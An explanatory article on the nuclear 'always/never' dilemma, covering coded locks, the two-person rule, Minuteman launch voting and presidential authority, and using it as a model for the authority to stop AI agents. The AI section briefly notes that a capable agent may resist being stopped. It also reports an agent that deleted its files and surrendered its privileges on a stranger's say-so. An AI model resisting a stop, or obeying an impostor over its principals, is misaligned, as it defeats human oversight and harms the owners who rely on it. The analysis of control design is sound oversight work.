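# The always/never dilemma of nuclear command and control as a model for the authority to stop AI systems

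## What is the always/never dilemma?

The always/never dilemma is a problem in nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, rules and communications through which a state looks after its nuclear weapons and, if necessary, orders their use. A state that relies on these weapons wants them always to work when the proper authority gives the order and never to work without it, but steps towards one aim often set back the other. Anyone who wants a dependable way to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems seems to face a similar conflict, because they want a halt always to work when properly ordered and never to happen otherwise.

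### Where the idea comes from

The name comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux 2021) draws on that book to break down the two demands. "Always" requires reliability, meaning that the weapons, and the links between them and the people entitled to give the order, must survive an enemy's attack. "Never" requires safety, meaning that no weapon goes off through bad handling or bad design, and security, meaning that nobody uses one without authority. Besides the actions of a rogue officer, Arceneaux counts as unauthorised use the case of a commander who is about to be overrun and fires without asking, so as not to lose the weapons to the enemy.

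The political scientist Scott Sagan stated the dilemma bluntly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his book on nuclear weapons accidents. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan credits the phrase to Feaver and lists what American political leaders demanded of their military during the Cold War. The military commands had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time, and equally well in a first strike or after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States. They also had to avoid ever having a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan concluded that they had "been asked to do the impossible".

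Engineers faced the same two demands as a design requirement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary on the laboratories' weapons work up to 1991, takes its title from the assurances American policymakers wanted, that weapons would always work if called upon and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. A weapon might sit unused for decades and then have to work immediately.

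Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave a reason why each demand is absolute. The "always" demand matters because deterrence depends on the other side's beliefs. If an adversary comes to think that a massive or clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike first, and early in a crisis. A single accidental or unauthorised detonation, which the "never" demand rules out, might start an escalation that destroys whole societies. Failing to meet either demand can therefore lead to nuclear war, so a state cannot escape the dilemma by caring about only one of them.

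### Why the two demands conflict

Suppose a country fits all its nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code, and keeps the only copy of the code in the capital. A thief who steals a weapon cannot use it. Neither can a mutinous officer at a distant base or a frightened crew that has misread a radar screen. A code can do little more than this to ensure that the weapons are never used without authorization.

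If weapons can be fired only with a code sent from the capital, an attack that destroys the capital at the start of a war can leave willing crews with intact weapons they cannot fire. Specialists call this kind of attack decapitation. Cutting the lines that would carry the code has the same effect. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), makes the general point that sending out codes from a central authority in the middle of a war is not always practical. An adversary who knows about the arrangement also knows what to target, so a measure against misuse can make an attack more tempting.

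The obvious repair is to hand out copies of the code. Some invented figures show what that does. Say that any one holder has an even chance of being dead or out of reach after a surprise attack, and one chance in a hundred of misusing the code over some period. With a single holder, the country loses its power to respond in half of all such attacks and runs a 1% risk of misuse. With five holders, the chance of losing all of them falls to about 3%, while the chance that at least one misuses the code rises to about 5%. In general, if *p* is the chance of losing a holder and *q* the chance that a holder misuses the code, *n* holders give risks of *pⁿ* and 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. Adding holders always lowers the one and raises the other. (The formula treats the holders as independent. Real ones are not: one attack may kill several of them, and one false alarm may mislead several.)

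The same tradeoff applies to measures that involve no code. Arceneaux compares a state that stores its weapons fully assembled, ready for rapid use by whoever has them, with one that keeps them in pieces. Disassembled weapons are hard to misuse, but they take time to put together, and an enemy can use that time to destroy them.

Feaver calls the two broad approaches assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the decisions and as much physical hold on the weapons as they can. Under delegative control, commanders in the field have both the weapons and some freedom to decide. Narang ties these to what happens when no word comes from the centre. A force under assertive control then fails safe, meaning that it does not fire, while a force under delegative control fails deadly, because whoever holds the weapons can still fire them. A third term, failing impotent,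 describes a force that is unusable when the state needs it. Failing safe and failing impotent can be the same physical event. For example, a locked weapon without its code is safe in the hands of a thief but impotent in the hands of a crew that should be firing it.

Arceneaux and Narang both think the division into assertive and delegative states is too rigid. Soldiers have to deliver the weapons, so every state gives them the ability to use the weapons at some point, but states differ in when they do it. Narang hypothesizes that Pakistan's leaders keep tight control of their weapons in peacetime and would relax it early in a war with India, for fear of losing communications. He can't be sure, since states guard these arrangements closely. If he is right, a country can move most of the way from one side of the dilemma to the other within a single crisis.

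The trade-off is not exact, because spending can sometimes improve one side without much weakening the other. For example, sturdier communications help a real order get through without helping a thief. Feaver told the senators that earlier generations had found such improvements. He also said that no single best balance exists, because the right one depends on a country's adversaries and the technology of the day, so leaders should never treat the problem as solved.

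### Civilian control, the third demand

Always and never both depend on the idea of a proper order, but neither specifies who may give one. A junta whose generals decided everything among themselves could satisfy both. American political leaders also wanted civilians to control nuclear weapons far more closely than conventional ones. Feaver and Geers treat this demand as the third horn of a trilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter on what nuclear history can teach about cyber conflict. They add that some measures meant to secure strict civilian control worsened the conflict between always and never.

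Civilian control can cause failures on the always side. The civilians are few, many of them work in the same city, and hardly any have practised the decision. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of the officials in the line of presidential succession would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Civilians may also want time that commanders feel they don't have. If a field commander comes under attack while the political authorities hesitate, the choice may be to use the weapons or lose them, and a rule that reserves the decision for civilians then means losing them. Whether that counts as a failure depends partly on one's position. Feaver and Geers point out that civilians might accept the loss of some forces to keep a war from spreading, in which case the commander's frustration is a sign that civilian control is working as intended.

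The damage to the never side is less obvious. Feaver's testimony describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly higher commanders restrict their subordinates, to the point where the subordinates may be unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to work around the restrictions. Past reviews of the American system found such workarounds, which higher authorities had not properly understood. Leaders in that position have less control than they believe. This is one reason Feaver ranks the rules about who holds a code above the lock itself, and the people who apply the rules above both.

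The United States formally meets the third demand, civilian control, by allowing only the president to order the use of nuclear weapons. On paper, that control is complete. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds it precarious in practice, because whoever gives the president information and criteria for the decision gains enormous influence over it. Predelegation gives commanders authority in advance to act under stated conditions without a fresh order. It addresses the danger that the president is dead or unreachable, but Feaver and Geers judge that it weakens both the never side and civilian control.

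The always/never dilemma concerns whether weapons obey the right person, not whether that person's orders are right. If a president gives a disastrous order through the correct channel, the order is still a proper one, and a system built to satisfy always and never will carry it out. Feaver leaves the question of whether an order is right to the judgement of presidents, their advisers and the people down the chain of command.

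### Stopping an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent with access to a customer's account can cancel an order, while a chatbot only describes how to do it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal power to halt such systems, distinguishes two parts of an agent that are easy to confuse. The model, the trained component that produces text, can only output a request for an action. Conventional software around the model holds the passwords and connections and carries out the request.

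That arrangement gives several places to halt an agent. An operator can stop the surrounding program. Whoever controls the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other services, can revoke them, though the agent may then keep sending requests that fail. A developer can withdraw the model, which stops every agent that depends on the developer's service. The owner of the data centre can cut off the computing power. These people usually work for different organisations. Perez observes that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. A halt may also leave in place tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and a capable enough agent may resist being stopped.

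Stop authority is the recognised right to order an AI system halted or limited, which is different from having the technical means to do it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Nobody doubted that the company could do this, but there was a dispute over who should make the final decision on such a stop, and on what evidence. Perez finds the same split between right and means in a larger record of AI harms, which he had two language models classify. In roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, legal authority was mostly what was lacking for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, while technical capacity was mostly lacking for robots, vehicles and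 agents. The proportions are rough because they rest on the models' judgements about what might have happened, but they suggest that supplying only the right or only the means would leave many systems running.

A power to stop can go wrong in three ways. In a missed stop, a system that should have stopped keeps running, which can happen even when people have both the right and the means to stop it. Perez reports that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was free to use. He died ten days later. In an unauthorised stop, someone with no right to halt the system halts it. One AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger posing as its owner told it to. In an unjustified stop, someone who has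 the right to halt the system does so without a good reason. Anthropic objected to the June order largely on this ground, arguing that the weakness the government cited was narrow and already known, and that no harm had been shown. The government had pointed to a demonstrated way round the models' safeguards but published no specific finding, so it is hard for an outsider to say who was right.

Measures against one of these failures can make another more likely, and escalators are again the simplest example. Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. This looks much like the always/never dilemma, with one large difference. A nuclear force that does nothing is, on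 most days, doing what everyone wants, and the danger lies in its use. Once an AI system has begun to do harm, the danger lies in failing to stop it, so this may be the nuclear problem in reverse. The stop should always work when someone with the right to order it has good reason to, and an intruder or a usurper should never be able to use it.

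## How do coded locks on nuclear weapons work?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that a person can have the weapon without being able to use it. The earliest American bombs hardly needed one, because crews carried the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it on the way to the target. Anyone who stole a bomb without its capsule had only a large conventional explosive. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) dates the end of this arrangement to 1957. From then on, weapons left the factory with the nuclear material sealed inside, which made them quicker to use but meant that anyone who had a weapon also had its nuclear material.

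### The inspection of 1960

In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to keep strike forces on alert with complete nuclear weapons on the planes and missiles of America's allies, starting in July. Late that year a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

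*Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Effort* (Burr, 2014) retells a story about one airfield that Agnew told in the Sandia documentary *Always/Never*. A young American soldier was guarding German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear weapons. Agnew asked him what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In another published version, the soldier says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bombs instead. The details are uncertain, as one would expect of a memory recorded decades later, but the committee's findings at the time support the general picture.

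The committee thought the arrangement might be illegal. American law forbade any foreign government to possess an American atomic weapon, and in 1958 the Defense Department had assured Congress that it would keep the nuclear components apart from the planes and missiles. Officials instead spoke of "custody," a word that does not appear in that law. According to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978), NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean enough control that unauthorized access to a weapon would require force. Nobody specified how much force, so a single sentry could arguably satisfy the definition. The committee's report reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961, and its many recommendations included a PAL on every weapon in NATO Europe.

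Chet Holifield, who led the tour, explained the worry more fully in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), a secret hearing. He called American custody at the bases a token. Some host governments were unstable, and he wanted Americans to hold the master control in case of a seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt".

### Kennedy's order

On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. He gave the order in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM-160, 1962) and attached a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on what engineers could install quickly.

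Wiesner thought a lock might have any of four aims, each technically harder than the last:

1. to stop a deranged individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a tense period or in battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Existing safeguards gave some protection against a deranged individual. No equipment then available could guarantee that a captured weapon would stay useless, because that required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner still recommended the available equipment, which he expected to deter unauthorised use by troops and to be "probably decisive" against individuals.

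Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap for bombs that could not be fitted with the electromechanical one in the time available. It would cover the socket for a plug that the crew needed to arm the bomb, and the plugs would be stored in safes that could destroy their contents. He proposed nothing specific for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that posed a separate problem because it was so small and likely to be so close to the front line.

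Any level of command could hold the code. Wiesner wrote that, if circumstances demanded it, the American custodian beside the weapon could hold it, and the weapon would then be as ready for use as it had been without a lock. He meant this to reassure, but it also shows that the lock itself does little to determine who can use the weapon. Wiesner's memo leads almost directly to Feaver's view that the rules about who holds a code matter more than the lock.

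### From combination locks to Category F

The first mechanical locks took three digits. Later ones took four, so that two people could each know half the code. In the earlier invented example, each holder had a 50% chance of being lost in an attack and a 1% chance of misusing the code. If two holders are independent, the chance that both would misuse their halves is one in 10,000. But the weapon stays locked if either of them is missing, which would happen after three attacks in four. Splitting a code has the opposite effect to handing out copies of it.

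Published accounts sort the later locks into Categories A, B, C, D and F. Category A, for missiles, took a four-digit code, or five digits in some accounts, which the crew entered through a portable device. Category B, for bombs, let an aircrew operate the lock from the cockpit. Little is public about Category C, which may be only a late model of B. Category D takes a six-digit code and Category F a twelve-digit one.

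Longer codes are harder to guess, but the bigger change was that different codes could do different things. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a set of lecture slides based on open sources, lists separate codes for arming, disarming, testing and changing the code itself. Different groups of weapons can also have different codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group and leave the rest locked. This lets a leader release a few short-range weapons without releasing the whole arsenal. Some locks also accept a training code, which lets a crew rehearse the procedure without unlocking anything.

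A code becomes less secret as more people handle it, so it has to be changed periodically. This is slow when the weapons are spread across many sites. Every year, crews replace the launch codes for Minuteman missiles, which are kept in underground silos in the United States. Each visit to a launch site can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The newer locks also limit wrong guesses. After too many, or after an attempt to bypass the lock, the weapon permanently disables itself and has to go back to the factory. With a six-digit code and a hypothetical limit of five tries, a guesser has one chance in 200,000. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory started work on this idea in 1961 and had shown by 1964 that it would work, and the designers of Categories D and F adopted it. It solved the problem of seizure, which Wiesner had been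 unable to do. By 1987 specialists believed that even a captor with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot check this because the designs are secret.

A mechanism that disables a weapon makes it harder to guarantee that the weapon will always work when its use is authorized. A legitimate crew with a garbled code can lose the use of its weapon, just as a thief can. An intruder who cannot fire the weapon may still be able to disable it. The designers accepted these risks because a disabled weapon is a much smaller disaster than a stolen one that works.

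### Why the military objected, and why it came round

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, doubted that any single device could improve both safety and readiness. Early names for the coded lock included "prohibited action link" and "prescribed action link," but officials settled on "permissive action link," partly because it sounded less accusatory.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented the Chiefs' case to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962. He accepted that locks were useful where other nationals might get hold of a weapon. He wanted great caution about locking weapons strictly in American hands, because communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous" and American troops might find their weapons inoperative after an explosion destroyed a headquarters. The committee shared some of this fear. Its members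 had found one base in Europe that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. They also objected to locks on weapons aboard American ships, because they saw no benefit there and a possible delay.

Wiesner had already offered an answer. He thought the hardware was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and a headquarters that can send an order to fire can send the code with it. If the troops have to wait for an order anyway, the lock adds little to the message they must receive. That argument is good as long as orders arrive, but Lemnitzer was worried about the case where none came, which was also when the White House most wanted the weapons locked.

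The generals eventually saw an advantage in the locks. Plans for defending West Germany relied on short-range nuclear weapons, which had to be near the frontier, where a Soviet advance could overrun them in the first days of a war. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that Soviet troops might capture an unlocked weapon there, or a desperate junior officer might fire it. With locks, commanders could move weapons forward and, in a crisis, scatter them so that an enemy could not destroy them all in their depots. The units that received them would still need a code from higher command to fire them.

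Locks meant to prevent unauthorized use could also help ensure that weapons can be used when ordered, because locked weapons can be spread over many places, which makes the force harder to destroy. This benefit depends on the unlock code arriving, so communications become even more important.

### A slow rollout

Wiesner's schedule called for the last lock to be in place by August 1964. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the devices. In March 1963, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest priority the government could assign. Some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them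 without the president's permission.

In 1974, ten years after the target date, the Secretary of Defense learned that many short-range weapons in Europe still had no PALs. He learned this during an armed dispute, apparently either between Greece and Turkey or between the army and air force of one of them. Accounts differ, but some local commanders seem to have wanted the American weapons. Installation took about two more years. In 1981 roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, the type Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap nineteen years earlier. Older and newer types were still in service together in 1987. Elliott lists Category D or F locks on every bomb and cruise missile warhead in the 2005 arsenal.

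### Were the Minuteman codes set to 00000000?

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, made the best-known accusation about the American locks. In a 2004 column, reposted in *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), he wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, had quietly set the Minuteman locks to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch in wartime. The crews' checklist included confirming that no digit other than zero had been dialled in.

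The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with extracts from the Air Force's own manuals.

The manual in force in June 1973 gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches in the launch centre. This alone doesn't show that the zeros were the code, because they might have been only a resting position. The normal setting in the March 1978 manual, a row of P7s, was plainly not the code, since under that manual the crew had to replace it before a launch. But the earlier checklist, as Blair describes it, had no step for entering a code. The crew left the switches alone and turned a knob, which suggests that the zeros were the code.

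The most telling evidence is SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one member of a two-person crew sleep on duty. To compensate, it decided to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, ending their "independent launch capability". New panels would enable the missiles only with a code sent in the launch order. By SAC's own account, then, the crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles until 1977, although they also had to turn launch keys.

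The evidence for other parts of the story is thinner. Press reports date the zeros to as early as 1962, but the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still postponing a decision on locks for these missiles in August 1963. The evidence for SAC's motive is also largely Blair's word, since the passage he quotes explains why the arrangement ended, not why it began. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if it counts eight zeros as having no code, but that would concede Blair's main point that crews did not need a secret number to launch.

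Bellovin had a different objection. He thought Blair had confused PALs with use-control systems, the coded switches that govern the vehicle carrying a weapon. A PAL is inside the weapon and stays with it, whereas a coded switch on a launch system can prevent a launch but doesn't protect a warhead that someone has removed. Bombers have used both. On a B-1 standing alert, the ground crew was responsible for having the PALs unlocked before take-off, and a separate coded switch kept the aircrew from using the weapons until an authorisation arrived. Elliott points out that the eight digits fit none of the usual PAL categories, which supports Bellovin's view.

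The correction weakens the argument that the zeros prove PALs failed, but it does less to excuse the Air Force. Bellovin wrote that PALs dealt with the capture of weapons and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. That is roughly right for the European weapons, although Wiesner's aims did include restraining American troops. But SAC installed the Minuteman panels of 1977 specifically to prevent an unauthorised launch by a crew member.

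Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman missiles. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol, after which someone must still pull the trigger.

### Why submarines went without

Missile submarines had neither kind of coded control for decades. The dangers that had led to PALs hardly existed at sea, where no foreign troops had charge of the weapons and an enemy had little chance of capturing them. Communication was also far harder. Bellovin puts the speed of the radio link to a deeply submerged submarine at one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending the code alone would take about 40 minutes. A submarine can receive faster signals nearer the surface, but it is easier to find there.

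The Navy relied on people instead of coded locks. A launch required several keys, loudspeaker announcements and most of the crew to take part, so a captain acting alone would have failed. A few naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs, but these were active only ashore. Bellovin reports that the Navy had added a use-control system to its submarine missiles by 1997, though he cites no document for the date. The system was apparently a coded switch that controlled launching, like those on bombers, and not a lock inside each warhead.

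The Navy and SAC both feared that a code would not arrive when they needed it. The Navy's lack of locks was an acknowledged exception, and procedures on board were meant to compensate for it. The Minuteman missiles nominally had locks. Elliott writes that Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, had made sure the missiles got them, and an official in his position would naturally have relied on them. But SAC's fear gave it a strong reason to leave the locks open, and SAC also set the code. To find the problem, an inspector would have had to ask what the code was and who already knew it, as well as confirm that the panel was installed.

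## What does the two-person rule prevent?

Where codes were missing or left open, as on submarines and in the early Minuteman force, the military relied on the two-person rule, which requires that no one be able to carry out a critical act alone. Blair describes it as two qualified people watching each other whenever they come near a nuclear weapon or the equipment that controls it. The same idea applied to the mechanical locks with four-digit codes, since two people could each learn half the code.

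The second person has to be qualified enough to tell whether the first is doing the job properly. *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) reports that Minuteman trainees went through 25 to 30 sessions in a simulated control centre. The exercises ranged from reporting a fault at one missile site to launching a whole squadron of missiles.

The Air Force also screens everyone who has access to the weapons, under its Personnel Reliability Program. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the missile crews, Wiese reports that monitors check whether people are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. They try to weed out anyone who might launch without an order, which serves the never side of the dilemma, and anyone who might not turn the key when ordered, which serves the always side.

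### From the order to the key turn

Minuteman crews work in pairs on 24-hour shifts about 60 feet underground, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported after a demonstration in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* reports that each officer must affirm before entering that nobody is forcing them to.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* sets out what the crew of Delta One, a Cold War control centre, would have done with a launch order:

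1. An alarm sounds and both officers hear a coded message over the speaker.
2. They verify that the message is authentic.
3. They open a small red safe and take out two launch keys, and each officer puts one into his or her own console.
4. They strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out a series of codes, one character at a time, and the deputy checks and repeats each one.
5. They turn their keys in unison.

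Elliott adds that the codes for checking the message were in a safe that needed a key from each officer. From 1977, the crew also had to enter the unlock code that came with the order.

Reading the codes aloud guards against a mistake by one officer, and the keys guard against one officer who has decided to start a war. In Delta One the two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The Air Force moved its crews to a single shared console in the mid-1990s, according to Adkins in *ICBM Command and Control*, and distance was no longer much of an obstacle. Wiese describes the present key turn as moving a key and three other switches at the same time, which is presumably more than one person can manage. Air Force Global Strike Command states that no missileer has ever received an order to launch an armed Minuteman III at an adversary.

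Crews have not always followed the two-person rule. Blair writes that officers slept on duty for years in blatant violation of it, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. The unlock codes introduced in 1977 let SAC officially allow the naps. Before then, often only one of the two officers on watch was awake, and there was no secret code to compensate for the missing second person. Today one officer may nap as long as the blast door is shut. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the door open to more scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished two crews in 2013 for leaving the blast door open while one officer slept.

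### Votes, blocks and timers

Two officers who agree to launch can't do so promptly on their own. A Minuteman squadron has five control centres and 50 missiles, and buried cables let any centre command any missile in the squadron. A key turn in one centre counts as a single "launch vote". A prompt launch requires a second vote, from another centre or an airborne command post. If both votes come from the ground, at least four people have to act.

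In the original design, a centre could also vote against a launch. A committee reviewed the system before the first missiles went on alert, and its report, the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), describes how the votes, blocks and time limits worked together.

| Orders that reach the missiles | Result |
|---|---|
| One centre orders a launch and nobody objects | The missiles launch after six hours |
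| One centre orders a launch and another blocks it | The missiles go on hold |
| Two centres order a launch | The missiles launch |
| One centre orders a launch, another blocks it, and a further centre orders a launch | The missiles launch |

The six-hour rule mattered most if an attack had destroyed four of the five centres. Without it, the surviving crew could not have fired its 50 missiles. In peacetime, the six hours gave everyone else time to block a launch that a pair of officers had ordered through error, confusion or disloyalty.

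The last row of the table matters most to anyone designing a power to block, because that power can also be misused. A single enemy agent in one centre could have used it to stop the whole squadron from launching. A second launch order therefore overrode the block, so one dissenting crew could hold up one other crew but not two.

The committee found that after one launch order and one block, the missiles stayed primed until someone reset them at each silo. In the meantime, a single order from another centre would fire them, and crews waiting for the real order would be "quite trigger happy". Blocking one unauthorised launch therefore made the next one easier. The committee wanted the missiles to return to normal automatically after a short delay, provided that no single officer could block a launch permanently.

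Boeing and John Bower of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had similar plans for dropping the block. A launch order would lapse after about five minutes unless another centre joined in. One centre could then never launch alone, which would be a problem if it was the only one left. The proposed solution was to let a crew query the other centres electronically. If none replied, the crew's next order would be enough to launch, so the system would require consent only from centres that still existed.

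Some of the old scheme seems to have lasted. Elliott, writing in 2005, still describes a delay of several hours when only one centre votes. Wiese reports that several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, though he doesn't say how many. He adds that if every crew in the field were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. So even if every crew refused, that might not stop a launch either.

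The Air Force did let a single objector block a less urgent action, changing a missile's targets. An upgrade that began in 1973 let crews send new targeting data to a missile by cable, while a second centre checked the data as they went out. Any mismatch aborted the change. Presumably the Air Force could accept this because the missile still works after an aborted change.

### What a second person does not catch

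The two-person rule can fail if both people conspire. The U.S. Air Force committee called the requirement for two a "rule of thumb" that SAC used for almost everything, and admitted that nobody knew how likely collusion was. It thought Minuteman needed more than two people because 50 missiles could be launched at once. One proposal, to station an officer beside every silo with a switch that kept the missile disabled, would have doubled the cost of operating the missile over five years. The Air Force's developers also objected that people would relax the other precautions if they knew an officer was there. The committee thought this argument was weak because it concerned procedure and training. But in 1977 SAC installed a better lock precisely so that it could let half of each crew sleep, which supports the developers' objection.

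The committee also recommended a simple wall between the two officers during a launch, so that neither could coerce the other. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that otherwise depends on the two watching each other. Neither the wall nor the second centre rules out a larger plot. Elliott concluded that a small group of officers with the right clearances and positions could still launch, disable or steal a weapon.

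Honest officers can also make the same mistake. People often estimate the risk of a double failure by multiplying two small probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. The committee doubted that this holds for people in similar surroundings, and pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. Two launch officers have had the same training and are listening to the same speaker. The second centre adds two more people but no more information, because it acts on the same order. Blair explains in the 2018 article *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that crews assume an order came from the president if its codes match those in the safe. They have no independent way to check whether the attack it answers is real. Requiring a second person therefore guards well against one officer's madness but poorly against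 a mistake passed down to both.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. *Checks on the presidents ability to fire nuclear weapons* (2021), a blog post that draws on a Radiolab programme about him, notes that the Air Force expected officers at his level to carry out the order without questioning it. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

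Codes can show where an order came from, but not the state of mind of the person who gave it. Having launch officers check each other doesn't guard against the case Hering had found, a valid order from the top that is insane or merely unwise. But the Air Force had a reason for its attitude. If each crew waited until it was satisfied with the president's judgement, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched, and junior officers would be making a decision that belongs to an elected civilian. A check on the president's judgement would have to come before the order reached the crews.

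### The president's sole authority

The two-person rule applies to everyone except the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In Blair's account, the military first connects the president to senior advisers, and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. The president may then consult all the advisers or none. The defence secretary does not have to confirm the order, though many people believe otherwise. An officer in the Pentagon war room asks the president for a code that proves his or her identity, and the war room sends the order directly to the launch crews.

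Military command centres, not the president, hold the launch codes. The president has the right to order a strike and other people have the means to carry it out, but those people have no formal veto.

Blair liked that the arrangement keeps the decision out of military hands and is fast enough for responding to missiles that could arrive within 15 to 30 minutes. The same features let a president start a nuclear war without apparent cause. They can also lead a sensible president to make a rushed mistake, because a briefing on a suspected attack might last 30 seconds and leave about six minutes for the decision.

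### Proposals for a second signature

In late 2017, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed that before nuclear weapons could be used first, the defence secretary would have to confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Blair thought this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because the defence secretary's confirmation would help against a forged order sent through a hacked network. He doubted the value of the legal certification unless lawyers had worked out firm guidelines beforehand, since an attorney general with a few minutes and no preparation would probably just sign. Presidents also appoint both officials and can dismiss them, though replacing someone who refuses would take time and attract attention.

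The usual objection to requiring extra signatures is that they would slow a response under attack. Blair reports that in exercises, and in real alerts over missile activity in North Korea and elsewhere, word often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. A rule that required the attorney general's signature would then have made the force unusable. But Betts and Waxman aimed their proposal at first use, which a government could plan over days. The objection to their proposal is strongest when an enemy seems about to launch and the president wants to strike first.

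A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further by forbidding first use unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised a nuclear strike. The president could still respond to a confirmed nuclear attack. Blair worried that Congress would be too slow if an attack were imminent. He also noted that a president who had the authorisation could still make a terrible decision alone weeks later, when circumstances had changed. Congress has a stronger claim to decide on war than to rearrange the chain of command inside the executive branch, so the bill may be easier to defend legally than a requirement for a second signature. Congress could still press for that requirement by withholding money for new weapons.

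Some generals thought the existing system already contained a check. In 2017 a serving and a former head of Strategic Command said publicly that officers could refuse an illegal order. Blair was unconvinced, because the order would normally reach the launch crews at the same moment as the generals, and a countermanding order would almost certainly come too late. Military lawyers had also approved the war plans in advance, and a lawful order can still be disastrous. During the Watergate scandal, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange order from President Nixon. This was in effect a second signature, but it had no legal basis and depended on two officials who were willing to act against the president.

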